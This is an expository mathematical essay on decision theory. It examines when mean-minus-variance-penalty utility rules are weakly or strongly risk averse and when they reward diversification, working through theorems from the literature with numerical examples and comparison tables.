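A toss lowers the utility score only because the means differ, both under D and under mean minus variance. If two payoffs have the same mean and the same D, they have the same score, and every toss between them is worth as much as either. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) illustrates this for mean minus variance. Two institutions receive two risks by the toss of a fair coin, and agree beforehand on a payment that depends only on how the coin falls. With the reference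 pair, let whoever receives Y pay 0.5 to whoever receives X. Each institution then receives 1.5 with probability 1/2, and 0.5 or 2.5 with probability 1/4 each. The mean is 1.5 and the variance 0.5, so the toss is worth 1, the same as X and Y. Without the payment it is worth 0.75.

Wang and Wu prove that if a rule is continuous, and adding a sure amount to a payoff adds the value of that amount, then the rule can be concave in both payoffs and probabilities only if it is a multiple of the mean. To see why, suppose the rule values a sure amount at that amount. Concavity in probabilities then makes a payoff worth at least the average of its possible amounts, which is its mean, and concavity in payoffs makes it worth at most its mean, so its value must equal the mean. The result does not extend to quasiconcavity, because the certainty equivalent under exponential utility is quasiconcave in both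 payoffs and probabilities but lower than the mean for every risky payoff.

### From diversification to risk aversion, and back

The first of Dekel's three propositions is that strong risk aversion does not imply a preference for diversification, and rules like D are examples of this. The second is that a preference for diversification does imply strong risk aversion.

The proof uses payoffs whose average undoes a spread. The earlier spread of Y pays 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 or 4 with probability 1/4 each. Exchanging the 2 and the 4 gives a second payoff with the same distribution, so the two are equally valued. Half of each pays 1 or 3, which is Y, so someone who wants to diversify must like Y at least as much as its spread. If a spread replaces an amount with a ticket that has m equally likely prizes, the proof uses m payoffs, each with the prizes rotated one state further. Their equally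 weighted average pays the ticket's mean in all of those states. Continuity extends the argument to tickets with other probabilities.

The third proposition gives a sufficient condition. If a preference is strongly risk averse and quasiconcave in probabilities, it rewards diversification. For equally valued X and Y,

V(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ V(T) ≥ V(X).

The first inequality follows from strong risk aversion, because the toss T is a spread of the mix. The second follows from quasiconcavity in probabilities. In the numerical example, the 90 percent mix is worth 0.87 and the corresponding toss 0.58, so the first inequality holds. The second fails because S and G are each worth 1.00, more than the toss.

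Quasiconcavity in probabilities is not enough to guarantee a preference for diversification. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati give the example of a person with a strictly convex utility function, who likes risk. Expected utility is linear in probabilities and therefore quasiconcave, but this person prefers an equal chance of 0 or 2 to a sure 1. If two such bets pay out on opposite sides of the same coin, holding half of each pays 1 for sure, so the person prefers either bet alone.

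Nor is the condition necessary. Dekel keeps the form of D but limits the curvature of g relative to that of v. For payoffs between 0 and 1, v(x) = x − x²/4 and g(t) = 2.1t + 0.2t² meet the limits. Here v′ is at most 1, v″ is −0.5, g′ is at least 2.1 and g″ is 0.4. As money moves from one payoff to another, the second derivative of D is at most

(0.4 + 0.4 − 2.1 × 0.5) E[(X − Y)²] = −0.25 E[(X − Y)²].

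The convexity of g produces the two positive terms, and the concavity of v produces the negative one. D is therefore concave in payoffs and rewards diversification, even though g is convex and a toss between two equally valued payoffs with different means is worse than either payoff.

### Tobin's doubt about plungers

Dekel offers rules like D as an answer to Tobin, who doubted that plungers exist. The third proposition is that a risk-averse person who dislikes some mixes cannot have preferences that are quasiconcave in probabilities.

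This answer is slightly weaker than it sounds, because a person can dislike some mixes without putting everything in one asset. In the numerical example, a person free to choose any split between S and G would put about 44 percent in G. More generally, if v is smooth, someone who holds only a sure amount raises both scores by buying a little of any risk with a higher mean. In that case, D cannot describe those of Tobin's plungers who keep everything in cash while bonds have a positive expected return. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati's example comes closer, because an investor dividing money between its two payoffs puts everything in one of them.

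### The assumption of monotonicity

Dekel's propositions concern payoffs between 0 and 1 and continuous preferences that respect first-order stochastic dominance. Such preferences rank one payoff at least as high as another if, for every amount, the first has at least as high a chance of exceeding that amount. Mean minus variance does not satisfy this condition in general, so the propositions do not apply to it directly. Neither proof uses the condition, however. It serves to make two definitions of risk aversion equivalent, one about spreads and the other about replacing part of a lottery with its mean, and later theorems do not assume it.

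Mean minus variance ranks a fair coin toss between X and Y below both X and Y, so it is not quasiconcave in probabilities. For that reason, the third proposition would not explain why the rule rewards diversification, even without the assumption.

The propositions do apply in one case, mean minus k times variance with payoffs between 0 and 1 and k at most 1/2. The rule is then monotone because a payoff cannot exceed its mean by more than 1. With k = 1/2, a payoff of 0 or 1 with equal chance is worth 0.375, the same as a sure 0.375. Holding half of each is worth about 0.406, and a fair toss between them is worth about 0.373. This is a simpler example than Dekel's of a monotone rule that rewards diversification without being quasiconcave in probabilities. There is no such case for the standard deviation or the fourth root of variance, because even on this range a rule with either penalty rejects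 some free tickets.

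## Mean minus a penalty that falls as variance grows

Every penalty so far rises with the variance, and this makes the rules strongly risk averse. He and colleagues built a counterexample from a penalty that falls over part of its range:

V(X) = E[X] − v|2 − v|, where v = Var(X).

The penalty rises from 0 to 1 as the variance goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at a variance of 2, and then rises without limit. For a variance v of up to 2, it equals 1 − (1 − v)².

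### A spread that improves a payoff

The penalty is never negative, so the rule is weakly risk averse. It is not strongly risk averse, because it values some spreads of Y above Y itself. Y has variance 1 and is still worth 1. The earlier spread of Y, which pays 1, 2 or 4, has variance 1.5 and a penalty of 0.75, so it is worth 1.25. Adding to Y an independent bet that wins or loses 1 with equal chance raises the variance to 2 and the value to 2, the same as receiving the mean for certain.

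Cohen (2008), in *Risk Perception, Risk Attitude and Decision*, gives a plausible motive for weak aversion without strong. A person may avoid risk entirely when that is possible, but when every option is risky choose the riskier one in the hope of the best result. Cohen also lists three ways of reducing a risk that has five equally likely outcomes. With the amounts in thousands, the rule values them as follows:

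| Payoff | Amounts | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle outcomes moved to the mean | −2, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1.6 | −0.64 |
| All gaps narrowed | −1.25, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.25 | 0.725 | −0.92 |
| All risk removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing all of the risk does not raise the value the rule assigns, and removing only part of it lowers that value. John Quiggin proposed a weaker condition than strong risk aversion, called monotone risk aversion, which rules out a preference only for spreads that widen the gaps between outcomes throughout the distribution. The third row shows that the rule fails this condition too.

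It also violates monotonicity, since it values an even chance of 1.9 or nothing at −0.04. X and Y still tie at 1, but it ranks mixes with less than about 62 percent in Y above both and mixes with more than that below both.

### Three assets and three states

Suppose three states are equally likely, and three assets each pay 3 in a different state and nothing in the other two. Each asset has mean 1 and variance 2, so it is worth 1. The last row of the table replaces the second asset with an independent copy of the first.

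| Holding | Amounts | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset | 3, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Half each of two assets | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A third each of all three | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half each of two independent copies | 3 with 1/9, 1.5 with 4/9, 0 with 4/9 | 1 | 0 |

Any mix of the three assets has mean 1 and a variance v of at most 2, so its value is (1 − v)². The value is 1 for a single asset or equal thirds of all three, and below 1 for every other mix. An investor who starts with one asset and gradually moves money into a second does worst with about 21 percent in the second, where the variance is 1 and the value is 0.

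Any two of the assets are identically distributed and antimonotonic. The fourth-root penalty never makes a mix of payoffs with equal means and variances worse than the payoffs in it, but this rule can do so even when the payoffs have the same distribution and partly offset each other.

The investor never prefers a larger pool of independent copies to a single copy either, even though a pool of a hundred carries little risk. An equal mix of n copies has variance 2/n and is worth (1 − 2/n)², which is 1 for a single copy, 0.25 for four, 0.64 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred.

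This penalty is not a realistic description of people, but a more reasonable rule can behave the same way. In Yaari's dual theory, a payoff of z with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth z·f(p), where f is an increasing function that turns probabilities into weights. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati recall that a person who follows this rule is weakly risk averse exactly when f(p) ≤ p for every p, and strongly risk averse exactly when f is convex. Suppose f rises in straight lines from 0 at p = 0 to 0.3 at p = 1/3, 0.4 at p = 2/3 and 1 at p = 1. This f never exceeds p but is not convex, so the person is weakly but not strongly risk averse. One asset is then worth 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, half each of two is worth 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and a third of each is worth 1. More money is always better under this rule, so the dislike of partial diversification does not depend on a failure of monotonicity.

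### Mixes that remove all risk

A portfolio with a third in each of the three assets pays 1 for sure, and under both rules it is at least as good as any single asset. This fits the preference for sure diversification described earlier, which is a taste for riskless mixes of equally valued payoffs. Chateauneuf and Tallon introduced this concept.

Chateauneuf and Lakhnati prove that this preference is equivalent to weak risk aversion. They assume that the person can compare all payoffs, is indifferent between identically distributed ones and prefers larger sure amounts. They also assume compact continuity, which means that if a sequence of payoffs within fixed bounds converges in distribution to X, and each payoff is at least as good as Y, then X is at least as good as Y. The same holds with "at most as good". The rule with the falling penalty meets all these conditions because they require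 monotonicity only among sure amounts.

Weak risk aversion implies the preference by much the same argument as for the fourth-root rule. A riskless mix of the payoffs pays at least the lowest of their means, and receiving that mean for certain is at least as good as any of the payoffs.

The other direction uses rotated payoffs, as Dekel's proof did. For example, the three assets are the three rotations of 3, 0, 0. When a payoff's amounts are equally likely, a person values all its rotations equally, and an equal mix of them pays the mean in every state. A person with a preference for sure diversification must therefore like the mean at least as much as the payoff. Compact continuity extends the result to all bounded payoffs, because payoffs with equally likely amounts can approximate any of them.

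The definition has to allow mixes of more than two payoffs. In the dual theory, a taste for riskless mixes of two payoffs requires only that f(p) + f(1 − p) ≤ 1, as Chateauneuf and Lakhnati report from earlier work by Abouda and Chateauneuf. Suppose f rises in straight lines between its endpoints and the points f(1/3) = 0.4 and f(2/3) = 0.5. This f meets the condition, so a person with these weights likes every riskless mix of two equally valued payoffs. But the same person values one of the three assets at 1.2, more than its mean, and so prefers it to the sure 1 from mixing all three.

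Insurance gives another way to describe the same attitude. Suppose a person's wealth will be 4, 2 or 0 in the three states. A contract that pays 0, 2 or 4 in those states guarantees wealth of 4. Another contract at the same price might pay the same amounts with the same probabilities but in different states, such as 4, 0 or 2. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity*, prove that a person is weakly risk averse exactly when they always like full insurance at least as much as such an alternative. Their theorem assumes only that preferences are transitive and depend on nothing but the distribution of wealth.

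They connect strong risk aversion with partial insurance in a similar way. A contract that covers half of the loss pays 0, 1 or 2 and leaves wealth of 4, 3 or 2, which is worth about 2.11 under the falling penalty. A contract that pays 1, 0 or 2 leaves wealth of 5, 2 or 2, which has the same mean but a higher variance of 2, and is worth 3. So a person who follows the rule never objects to full insurance but may reject partial insurance in favour of a badly matched contract.

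### Mixes of identically distributed payoffs

Strong risk aversion corresponds to what Chateauneuf and Lakhnati call "strong diversification", which means liking every mix of two identically distributed payoffs at least as much as either payoff alone. A penalty that falls as variance grows violates this condition, because an equal split between two such assets is worth 0.25, less than either asset alone.

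A strongly risk-averse person welcomes every mix of identically distributed payoffs, because the mix is never riskier than either payoff. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati's proof of the converse uses transfers between states. A Pigou–Dalton transfer takes money from a state with a high amount and gives it to an equally likely state with a lower one, without reversing the order of any two states. Every such transfer is a mix of the original payoff and the same payoff with the two states' amounts swapped. For example, moving 1 from the first state to the second turns 3, 0, 0 into 2, 1, 0, which is two thirds of the original payoff plus one third of 0, 3, 0. When states are equally likely, a finite series of transfers leads from any payoff to any less risky one with the same mean. A person who welcomes every mix of identically distributed payoffs welcomes each transfer in the series, and therefore welcomes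 the less risky payoff. The falling penalty makes the transfer from 3, 0, 0 to 2, 1, 0 unwelcome, as it lowers the value from 1 to about 0.11.

The theorem assumes compact continuity and strict monotonicity, which means that a payoff must be strictly better if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every amount and a higher chance of reaching some. Strict monotonicity excludes mean minus variance and the other variance-based rules. The theorem as stated needs this assumption because it concludes that the person respects second-order stochastic dominance. To do so, the person must rank two payoffs the way all increasing concave utilities do whenever those utilities give the same ranking, even if the payoffs have different means. Mean minus variance ranks every mix of identically distributed payoffs at least as high as the payoffs themselves, but it can rank 1, 2, 3, 5 below 1, 2, 3,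 4.

He and colleagues compare only payoffs with equal means, as in the usual definition of strong risk aversion, and do not require monotonicity or completeness. Their version covers all rules that subtract a power of the variance from the mean, as well as Markowitz's partial ranking.

### What each kind of mixing implies

He and colleagues ask what follows if a person welcomes mixing only for certain pairs of payoffs. They assume throughout that preferences are transitive and depend only on distributions. Their first three theorems are:

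| Pairs the person likes to mix | Implication | Continuity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Antimonotonic and identically distributed (Theorem 1) | Weak risk aversion | Upper semicontinuity |
| Exchangeable, or all identically distributed (Theorem 2) | Strong risk aversion | Upper semicontinuity |
| Independent and identically distributed (Theorem 3) | Weak risk aversion | Compact upper semicontinuity |

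Strong risk aversion in turn implies a preference for all of these mixes, so Theorem 2 is an equivalence. In the other two theorems, preferring the mixes is a strictly stronger condition than weak risk aversion and a strictly weaker one than strong risk aversion. The examples with three assets and with independent copies show that weak risk aversion does not imply this preference. For rules that subtract a function of the variance from the mean, however, a preference for any one of these kinds of mix implies that the penalty never falls as variance grows.

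Upper semicontinuity is a mild requirement. If every payoff in a sequence is at least as good as Y, and the largest difference in any state between the payoffs and their limit shrinks to zero, then the limit must also be at least as good as Y. Compact upper semicontinuity requires the same conclusion for any sequence that stays within fixed bounds and converges in distribution. This condition is harder to satisfy because more sequences converge in this second sense.

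### Averaging a payoff with its reverse

The proof of Theorem 1 repeatedly averages a payoff with its reversed copy, as was done with the fourth-root rule. Each averaging at least halves the range. To see why, let u be a random number between 0 and 1, and let Q(u) be the amount a fraction u of the way through the outcomes of X, ordered from lowest to highest. The reversed copy is then Q(1 − u).

Let m be the median, Q(1/2). For every u, one of the two amounts is at most m and the other is at least m. Their average therefore lies between

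(lowest amount + m)/2 and (m + highest amount)/2.

These limits are half the original range apart. After n steps, the range is at most 1/2ⁿ of the original, so in every state the payoff is within that distance of E[X]. A person who likes these mixes finds each step at least as good as the one before, so by upper semicontinuity the limit E[X] is at least as good as X.

With the falling penalty, the payoff 3, 0, 0 has a value of 1. The first three steps change the value to 0.25, 0.77 and 0.94, and further steps bring it back towards 1. The person dislikes the first step but likes the later ones, and is as happy with the final sure amount as with the original payoff.

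Theorem 2 applies the same procedure to the noise in a spread. If Y is a spread of X, it has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero for each amount of X. The proof holds X fixed at each amount and repeatedly averages the noise with its reversed copy. X plus the noise and X plus the reversed copy are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged, so a person who likes exchangeable mixes welcomes every step. If X has finitely many possible amounts, the noise shrinks to zero in all states together, and the limit is X. For other payoffs, the proof approximates X by less risky payoffs with finitely many amounts.

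The spread of Y that pays 1, 2 or 4 shows why Theorem 2 needs a wider class of pairs. Dekel's proof recovers Y by averaging this spread with a copy that swaps the 2 and the 4. The two payoffs are exchangeable but not antimonotonic, because both are lowest in the same states. Under the falling penalty, each is worth 1.25, while Y, their equal mix, is worth 1.

A liking for mixes of payoffs that always rise and fall together has no such implications. He and colleagues describe a class of rules, one of which values a payoff at the expected value of the higher of two independent draws from it. Under this rule, a mix of equally valued payoffs that move together has the same value as each payoff alone. But the rule is risk-seeking, and values each of the three assets at 5/3, above the mean of 1.

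### Why independent copies need more continuity

The proof of Theorem 3 replaces the reversed copy with an independent one. Averaging two independent copies of X, then two independent copies of that average, and so on, gives the average of 2ⁿ independent copies of X after n steps. This converges to E[X] by the law of large numbers. If the person finds each average at least as good as the one before, E[X] should be at least as good as X.

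The range does not shrink, though. The average of any number of independent copies of the three-state asset is still 3 if every copy pays 3. This becomes extremely unlikely as the number of copies grows, but never impossible, so the average does not approach 1 uniformly across states, and ordinary upper semicontinuity implies nothing about the limit.

The difference matters, for example, when a person values a payoff by its highest possible amount. The highest amount of a mix of independent payoffs is the weighted average of their highest amounts, so this person is indifferent to mixing independent payoffs they value equally. Yet they value the three-state asset at 3 and a sure 1 at 1. Their preference is upper semicontinuous in the ordinary sense but not in the compact sense, because every average in the sequence is worth 3 to them and the limit is worth 1.

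Even with compact continuity, a person who likes mixing independent payoffs need not be strongly risk averse. He and colleagues give an example which, with the signs reversed so that larger sure amounts are better, values a payoff at

R(X) = ln E[exp(−X)] − ln E[exp(−2X)].

Under R, a sure amount is worth itself, the value of a sum of independent payoffs is the sum of their values, and reducing a stake never lowers its value per unit. So a mix of independent payoffs is worth at least the weighted average of their values. But spreading out a payoff without changing its mean can raise its value. A bet that wins or loses 1 with equal chance is worth about −0.891, and replacing the win of 1 with an equal chance of 0.5 or 1.5 raises the value to about −0.886.

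These proofs assume bounded payoffs. He and colleagues extend all three theorems to payoffs with finite variance by defining convergence to mean that the expected squared difference from the limit goes to zero. Averages of independent copies also converge in this sense, so the same continuity condition works for all three theorems.

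## Which penalties on variance reward diversification

Three conditions on the penalty settle all the cases so far. Let

V(X) = E[X] − f(Var(X)),

where f is continuous and f(0) = 0, and let h(s) = f(s²) be the same penalty as a function of the standard deviation s. Then V

- is weakly risk averse exactly when f is never negative;
- is strongly risk averse exactly when f never decreases;
- rewards diversification over all pairs exactly when h never decreases and is convex, so that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points.

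The third condition concerns h, so f may be concave. For example, √v is concave in the variance v but linear in the standard deviation, which is enough to meet the condition.

The proofs assume that payoffs with every distribution are available, including independent ones. They use a fair bet Z that pays 1 or −1. For any s ≥ 0, the payoff sZ has mean zero and standard deviation s, so it is worth −h(s).

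### Proofs for risk aversion

The sure amount E[X] is worth E[X], while X is worth E[X] − f(Var(X)). The sure amount is therefore at least as good as X, for every X, exactly when f(v) ≥ 0 for every v ≥ 0. Every such v is the variance of some payoff, since √v Z has variance v.

If f never decreases, V is strongly risk averse, because a spread never lowers the variance. Conversely, suppose that V is strongly risk averse, and take two variances v < w. If we add to √v Z an independent bet that wins or loses √(w − v) with equal chance, the result is a spread of √v Z with mean zero and variance w. The spread cannot raise V, so −f(w) ≤ −f(v), and therefore f(w) ≥ f(v).

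### Proof for diversification

Suppose first that h is convex and never decreases, and let X and Y have standard deviations a and b. The standard deviation of the mix λX + (1 − λ)Y is at most λa + (1 − λ)b, by the Cauchy-Schwarz argument given earlier. Its penalty is therefore at most

h(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λh(a) + (1 − λ)h(b).

The bound on the penalty uses the fact that h never decreases, and the displayed inequality uses convexity. The mean of the mix is the weighted average of the two means, so V is concave and rewards diversification among any number of payoffs.

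Now suppose that V rewards diversification. For 0 ≤ s < t, the payoffs tZ and −tZ have the same distribution, so both are worth −h(t). Putting a fraction (t + s)/(2t) in the first and the rest in the second gives sZ. This mix must be worth at least as much as either payoff, so h(s) ≤ h(t). Therefore h never decreases.

Convexity takes one more step, because diversification says something only about equally valued payoffs. Take any X and Y, and let c = V(X) − V(Y). Adding a sure amount to a payoff raises V by that amount, so Y + c is worth the same as X. Diversification then gives

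V(λX + (1 − λ)(Y + c)) ≥ V(X).

The left side equals V(λX + (1 − λ)Y) + (1 − λ)c. Subtracting (1 − λ)c from both sides leaves

V(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λV(X) + (1 − λ)V(Y),

so V is concave. Applying this to the multiples sZ and tZ gives

h(λs + (1 − λ)t) ≤ λh(s) + (1 − λ)h(t),

which is the convexity of h.

*Intrinsic risk measures* (2016) uses the same shift by a sure amount to explain why quasiconvexity and convexity coincide for risk measures that respond to cash in this way. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues point out in *Risk Measures* that this response to cash is hard to defend when interest rates are uncertain. Without it, the principle that diversification should not increase risk is equivalent to quasiconvexity but not to convexity.

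The closest published version of the third condition is a theorem in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*. It covers the mean combined with an increasing function g of a deviation measure, and its proof also uses multiples of a single payoff. The paper also says the result holds for any function g, but that is false. The penalty h(s) = −s is convex, yet it gives the rule E[X] + SD(X), under which Y and 4 − Y are each worth 3 and their equal mix, a sure 2, is worth 2.

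### The threshold at one half

For the powers, h(s) = s^(2p). This function increases for every p > 0, so every rule in the family is strongly risk averse. It is convex exactly when 2p ≥ 1, so only powers of at least 1/2 reward diversification. Multiplying the penalty by k changes neither property.

The equal mix of the reference pair has mean 1.5 and variance 1/4, so its value is 1.5 − 4^(−p), compared with 1 for each of the two payoffs:

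| Power p | Value of the equal mix |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.629 |
| 0.25 | 0.793 |
| 0.4 | 0.926 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.438 |

With a fraction w in Y, the value is 1 + w − w^(2p). Every mix of X and Y is therefore worse than either alone when p is below 1/2, and better when p is above 1/2.

For other penalties, it is often quicker to test the slope. Since h′(s) = 2s f′(s²), a differentiable penalty rewards diversification exactly when √v f′(v) is never negative and never decreases. The slope of f may fall as the variance grows, but no faster than 1/√v. For example, if f(v) = ln(1 + v), then √v f′(v) = √v/(1 + v), which rises until v = 1 and then falls. Someone with this penalty never loses by mixing equally valued payoffs whose standard deviations are at most 1. But an equal mix of cash and an equally valued payoff with standard deviation 10 is worth 0.95 less to them than either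 alone.

### Payoffs with the same distribution

He and colleagues prove that, in general, a preference for mixes of identically distributed payoffs is a weaker condition than strong risk aversion if it is required only for antimonotonic pairs or only for independent pairs. When V depends only on the mean and the variance, each of these two conditions is equivalent to strong risk aversion.

Strong risk aversion implies both, as shown earlier. The earlier argument also proves the converse for antimonotonic pairs. It showed that h never decreases by using only a preference for mixing tZ and −tZ, which are antimonotonic and identically distributed.

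For independent pairs, take two independent copies of a payoff with variance v. A mix with weights λ and 1 − λ has variance (λ² + (1 − λ)²)v, which takes every value from v/2 to v as λ varies from 0 to 1. If a person likes these mixes, then f(w) ≤ f(v) for every w between v/2 and v. Repeating the argument from v/2, then from v/4 and so on, extends this to every positive w below v. Continuity then gives f(0) ≤ f(v).

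The proofs need continuity only in this last step. Suppose f is 0 at zero variance and −1 everywhere else, so the person gets a bonus of 1 for taking any risk. Mixing independent copies of a risky payoff never removes all the risk, so this person is indifferent between the payoff and such mixes, but prefers every risky payoff to getting its mean for certain.

Weak risk aversion also corresponds here to liking every riskless mix of two equally valued payoffs. An equal mix of sZ and −sZ is a sure 0, so someone who likes all such mixes must have h(s) ≥ 0 for every s. Under the dual theory, by contrast, liking riskless mixes of two payoffs was not enough to make a person weakly risk averse.

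He and colleagues also consider people who are indifferent to mixing. Under their conditions, indifference to all mixes of identically distributed payoffs is equivalent to risk neutrality. With a penalty on variance, such a person's f must be constant, and therefore zero. Indifference to mixing a risk with equally valued cash implies only that h(s) is proportional to s, as in mean minus standard deviation.

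### Mixing only with cash

A weaker requirement is that a person should never object to replacing part of a risky payoff with equally valued cash. Han, Wang and colleagues call this quasi-star-shapedness in *Cash-Subadditive Risk Measures Without Quasi-Convexity* (2025).

If X has mean μ and standard deviation s, the equally valued sure amount is c = μ − h(s). A mix with a fraction λ in X is worth

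λμ + (1 − λ)c − h(λs) = c + λh(s) − h(λs).

This is at least c exactly when h(λs) ≤ λh(s). The demand therefore holds for all payoffs exactly when h(s)/s, the penalty per unit of standard deviation, never decreases. The star-shaped risk measures of Castagnoli and colleagues use the same idea. Righi and Moresco (2022), in *Star-Shaped deviations*, extend it to measures of dispersion. Their setting is closer to the present case because it does not require monotonicity.

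Every convex h with h(0) = 0 meets the weaker requirement, including h(s) = s^(2p) for p ≥ 1/2. When p < 1/2, this h fails the requirement because h(s)/s = s^(2p−1) falls as s grows. The threshold for powers is therefore p = 1/2, the same as under the full requirement.

The demand does not imply risk aversion, since the penalty −s also passes. But if h is never negative as well, then for s < t

h(s) ≤ (s/t)h(t) ≤ h(t),

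so h never decreases. A weakly risk-averse person who accepts mixing with cash is therefore strongly risk averse.

Righi and Moresco note that a subadditive measure of dispersion is star-shaped only if it grows in proportion to the payoff. This explains why merging and downsizing have such different effects under the fourth-root rule. When the penalty uses a power of variance, adding two whole payoffs never lowers their total value if the power is at most 1/2, and replacing part of a payoff with equally valued cash never lowers its value if the power is at least 1/2. Only the standard deviation, where the power is exactly 1/2, has both properties.

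### Penalties that welcome cash but not every mix

Accepting cash is not enough for diversification in general. Consider

h(s) = s min(1, max(0, 10(s − 1))).

This penalty is zero up to a standard deviation of 1, rises steeply between 1 and 1.1, and equals the standard deviation from there on. The ratio h(s)/s rises from 0 to 1 and never falls, so mixing with cash is always acceptable. Z, which pays −1 or 1, and 1.2 + 1.2Z, which pays 0 or 2.4, are perfectly correlated. Their standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, and both are worth 0. Their equal mix, however, has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1.1, so it is worth 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5.

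Making the payoffs independent only partly solves the problem. If the two payoffs depend on separate coins, an equal mix of them has a standard deviation of about 0.78 and no penalty, so it gains 0.6. But a mix with 92 percent in the riskier payoff has a mean of 1.104 and a standard deviation of 1.107, and it loses about 0.003.

A penalty equal to the variance or the standard deviation, whichever is smaller, behaves better. As a function of the standard deviation it is h(s) = min(s², s). It never punishes a mix of equally valued payoffs that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. To see this, note that f(v) = min(v, √v) never grows faster than in proportion to v, so f(v + w) ≤ f(v) + f(w). The penalty on a mix of two uncorrelated payoffs with standard deviations a and b is therefore at most

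h(λa) + h((1 − λ)b) ≤ λh(a) + (1 − λ)h(b),

where the inequality holds because h(s)/s never decreases. Negative correlation lowers the variance of the mix further, and antimonotonic payoffs never have a positive correlation.

However, h is not convex, because its slope drops from 2 to 1 at s = 1. Two equally valued, perfectly correlated payoffs with standard deviations 0.5 and 1.5 have penalties of 0.25 and 1.5, which average 0.875. Their equal mix has standard deviation 1 and a penalty of 1, so it is worth 0.125 less than either payoff. With these standard deviations, the equal mix is worth less than either payoff only when the correlation is above 2/3.

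Righi and Moresco prove that every star-shaped measure of dispersion gives each payoff the lowest value it receives from some family of convex measures, and that any measure built in this way is star-shaped. Here the family has two members, the variance and the standard deviation.

The table compares the penalties. The last three columns show whether, under each penalty, a person always accepts a mix of a risk and equally valued cash, of equally valued independent payoffs, and of any equally valued payoffs.

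| Penalty | Weakly risk averse | Strongly risk averse | Cash | Independent payoffs | All payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Standard deviation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Smaller of variance and standard deviation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| s min(1, max(0, 10(s − 1))) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fourth root of variance | yes | yes | no | no | no |
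| ln(1 + variance) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| v\|2 − v\| | yes | no | no | no | no |
| −s | no | no | yes | no | no |

### How much diversification to demand

Many writers hold that any sensible rule must reward diversification. De Giorgi and Mahmoud trace the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 advised dividing goods exposed to danger into several portions, and find it again in Markowitz and in the modern literature on risk measures. But Bernoulli's advice was meant to avoid losing everything at once, and Markowitz warned against portfolios whose securities all do badly together. Their arguments support mixing risks that are not closely correlated, which is less than Dekel's definition requires.

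He and colleagues call the full demand "quite demanding" because it covers payoffs that do not hedge each other. Investors may want to diversify only in some situations, such as when combining positions that offset each other or pooling uncorrelated assets. The full demand is also harder to check against behaviour, because a test would have to cover every way two payoffs can move together.

Under a penalty on variance, a person who accepts every mix of two equally valued payoffs that rise and fall together must accept all other mixes of equally valued payoffs too. The payoffs sZ and tZ rise and fall together, even after adding cash to one of them, so the earlier proof that h is convex still applies. To show that h never decreases, take Y and the earlier payoff of 0 or 2.5, which have the same mean and variance, and let the 0 occur only when Y pays 1. These payoffs also rise and fall together,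 but their correlation is 0.5, so their mixes have standard deviations as low as 0.87. Repeating this at smaller and smaller scales, as with independent copies, completes the proof.

The dispute is therefore largely about the size of a risk. Suppose two payoffs are perfectly correlated and have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. Apart from sure amounts, they are the same bet at stakes of 0.5 and 1.5, and an equal mix of them is that bet at a stake of 1, so mixing them provides no hedge. If the small and large stakes are equally good, convexity requires the medium stake to be at least as good as either.

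Dekel notes that a preference for diversification is useful because it makes preferences over assets quasiconcave, which helps to show that an investor's demand for assets is continuous. Demand can jump when the penalty is the smaller of the variance and the standard deviation. Suppose an investor with this penalty can take on any amount of a risk up to a standard deviation of 3. As the expected return per unit of standard deviation rises from zero, the investor gradually takes more risk, up to a standard deviation of about 0.55. When the return reaches about 1.10, the investor jumps to 3 and never chooses anything in between. Under mean minus standard deviation, the investor also switches between extremes, but at the switching point the amounts in between are just as good.

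Finding the best portfolio is also easier when V is concave, because a portfolio that no small change improves is then the best one. Castagnoli and colleagues show that this advantage is limited, because a star-shaped measure is the minimum of convex ones, so an investor can solve the problem for each convex measure and keep the best answer. If the measure is the smaller of variance and standard deviation, the investor solves two familiar problems, one with variance and one with standard deviation.

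They also describe institutions that have good reasons to use non-convex measures. A derivatives dealer may have a choice of clearing houses, each with a convex charge for risk, but be unable to use all of them for one deal. The dealer pays the lowest charge available, and the minimum of convex charges need not be convex. If one clearing house charged the variance and another the standard deviation, the dealer would face the penalty min(s², s), which disfavors some mixes because the deal can't be split. A dealer who could divide the position between them would pay s² up to a standard deviation of 1/2 and s − 1/4 beyond it, which is convex.

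Combining expert opinions can have the same effect. If several experts each propose a convex measure, their average is also convex, but it is sensitive to outliers. A supervisor who instead uses the median, or a weighted average of the highest and lowest proposals, generally gets a measure that is star-shaped but not convex. Castagnoli and colleagues suggest the weighted average as a compromise for capital charges in the European Central Bank's asset purchases.

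Another example is a decision maker who can act to reduce a risk. A firm that can protect itself against only one of two dangers may reasonably prefer full exposure to either one over half exposure to each, because no single precaution protects against both.

Some other examples are less persuasive as objections. Han and colleagues consider the expected loss that a policyholder bears after insurance. Suppose the holder pays the first 1 of any loss and the insurer pays the rest. A sure loss of 0.5 and an even chance of losing 0 or 4 both cost the holder 0.5 on average. A mix of half of each gives an even chance of losing 0.25 or 2.25, which costs the holder 0.625 on average. The holder has a sound reason to avoid the mix, but is not risk averse, because the insurer bears the large losses. We can therefore learn little from this case about what to expect from people who dislike risk.

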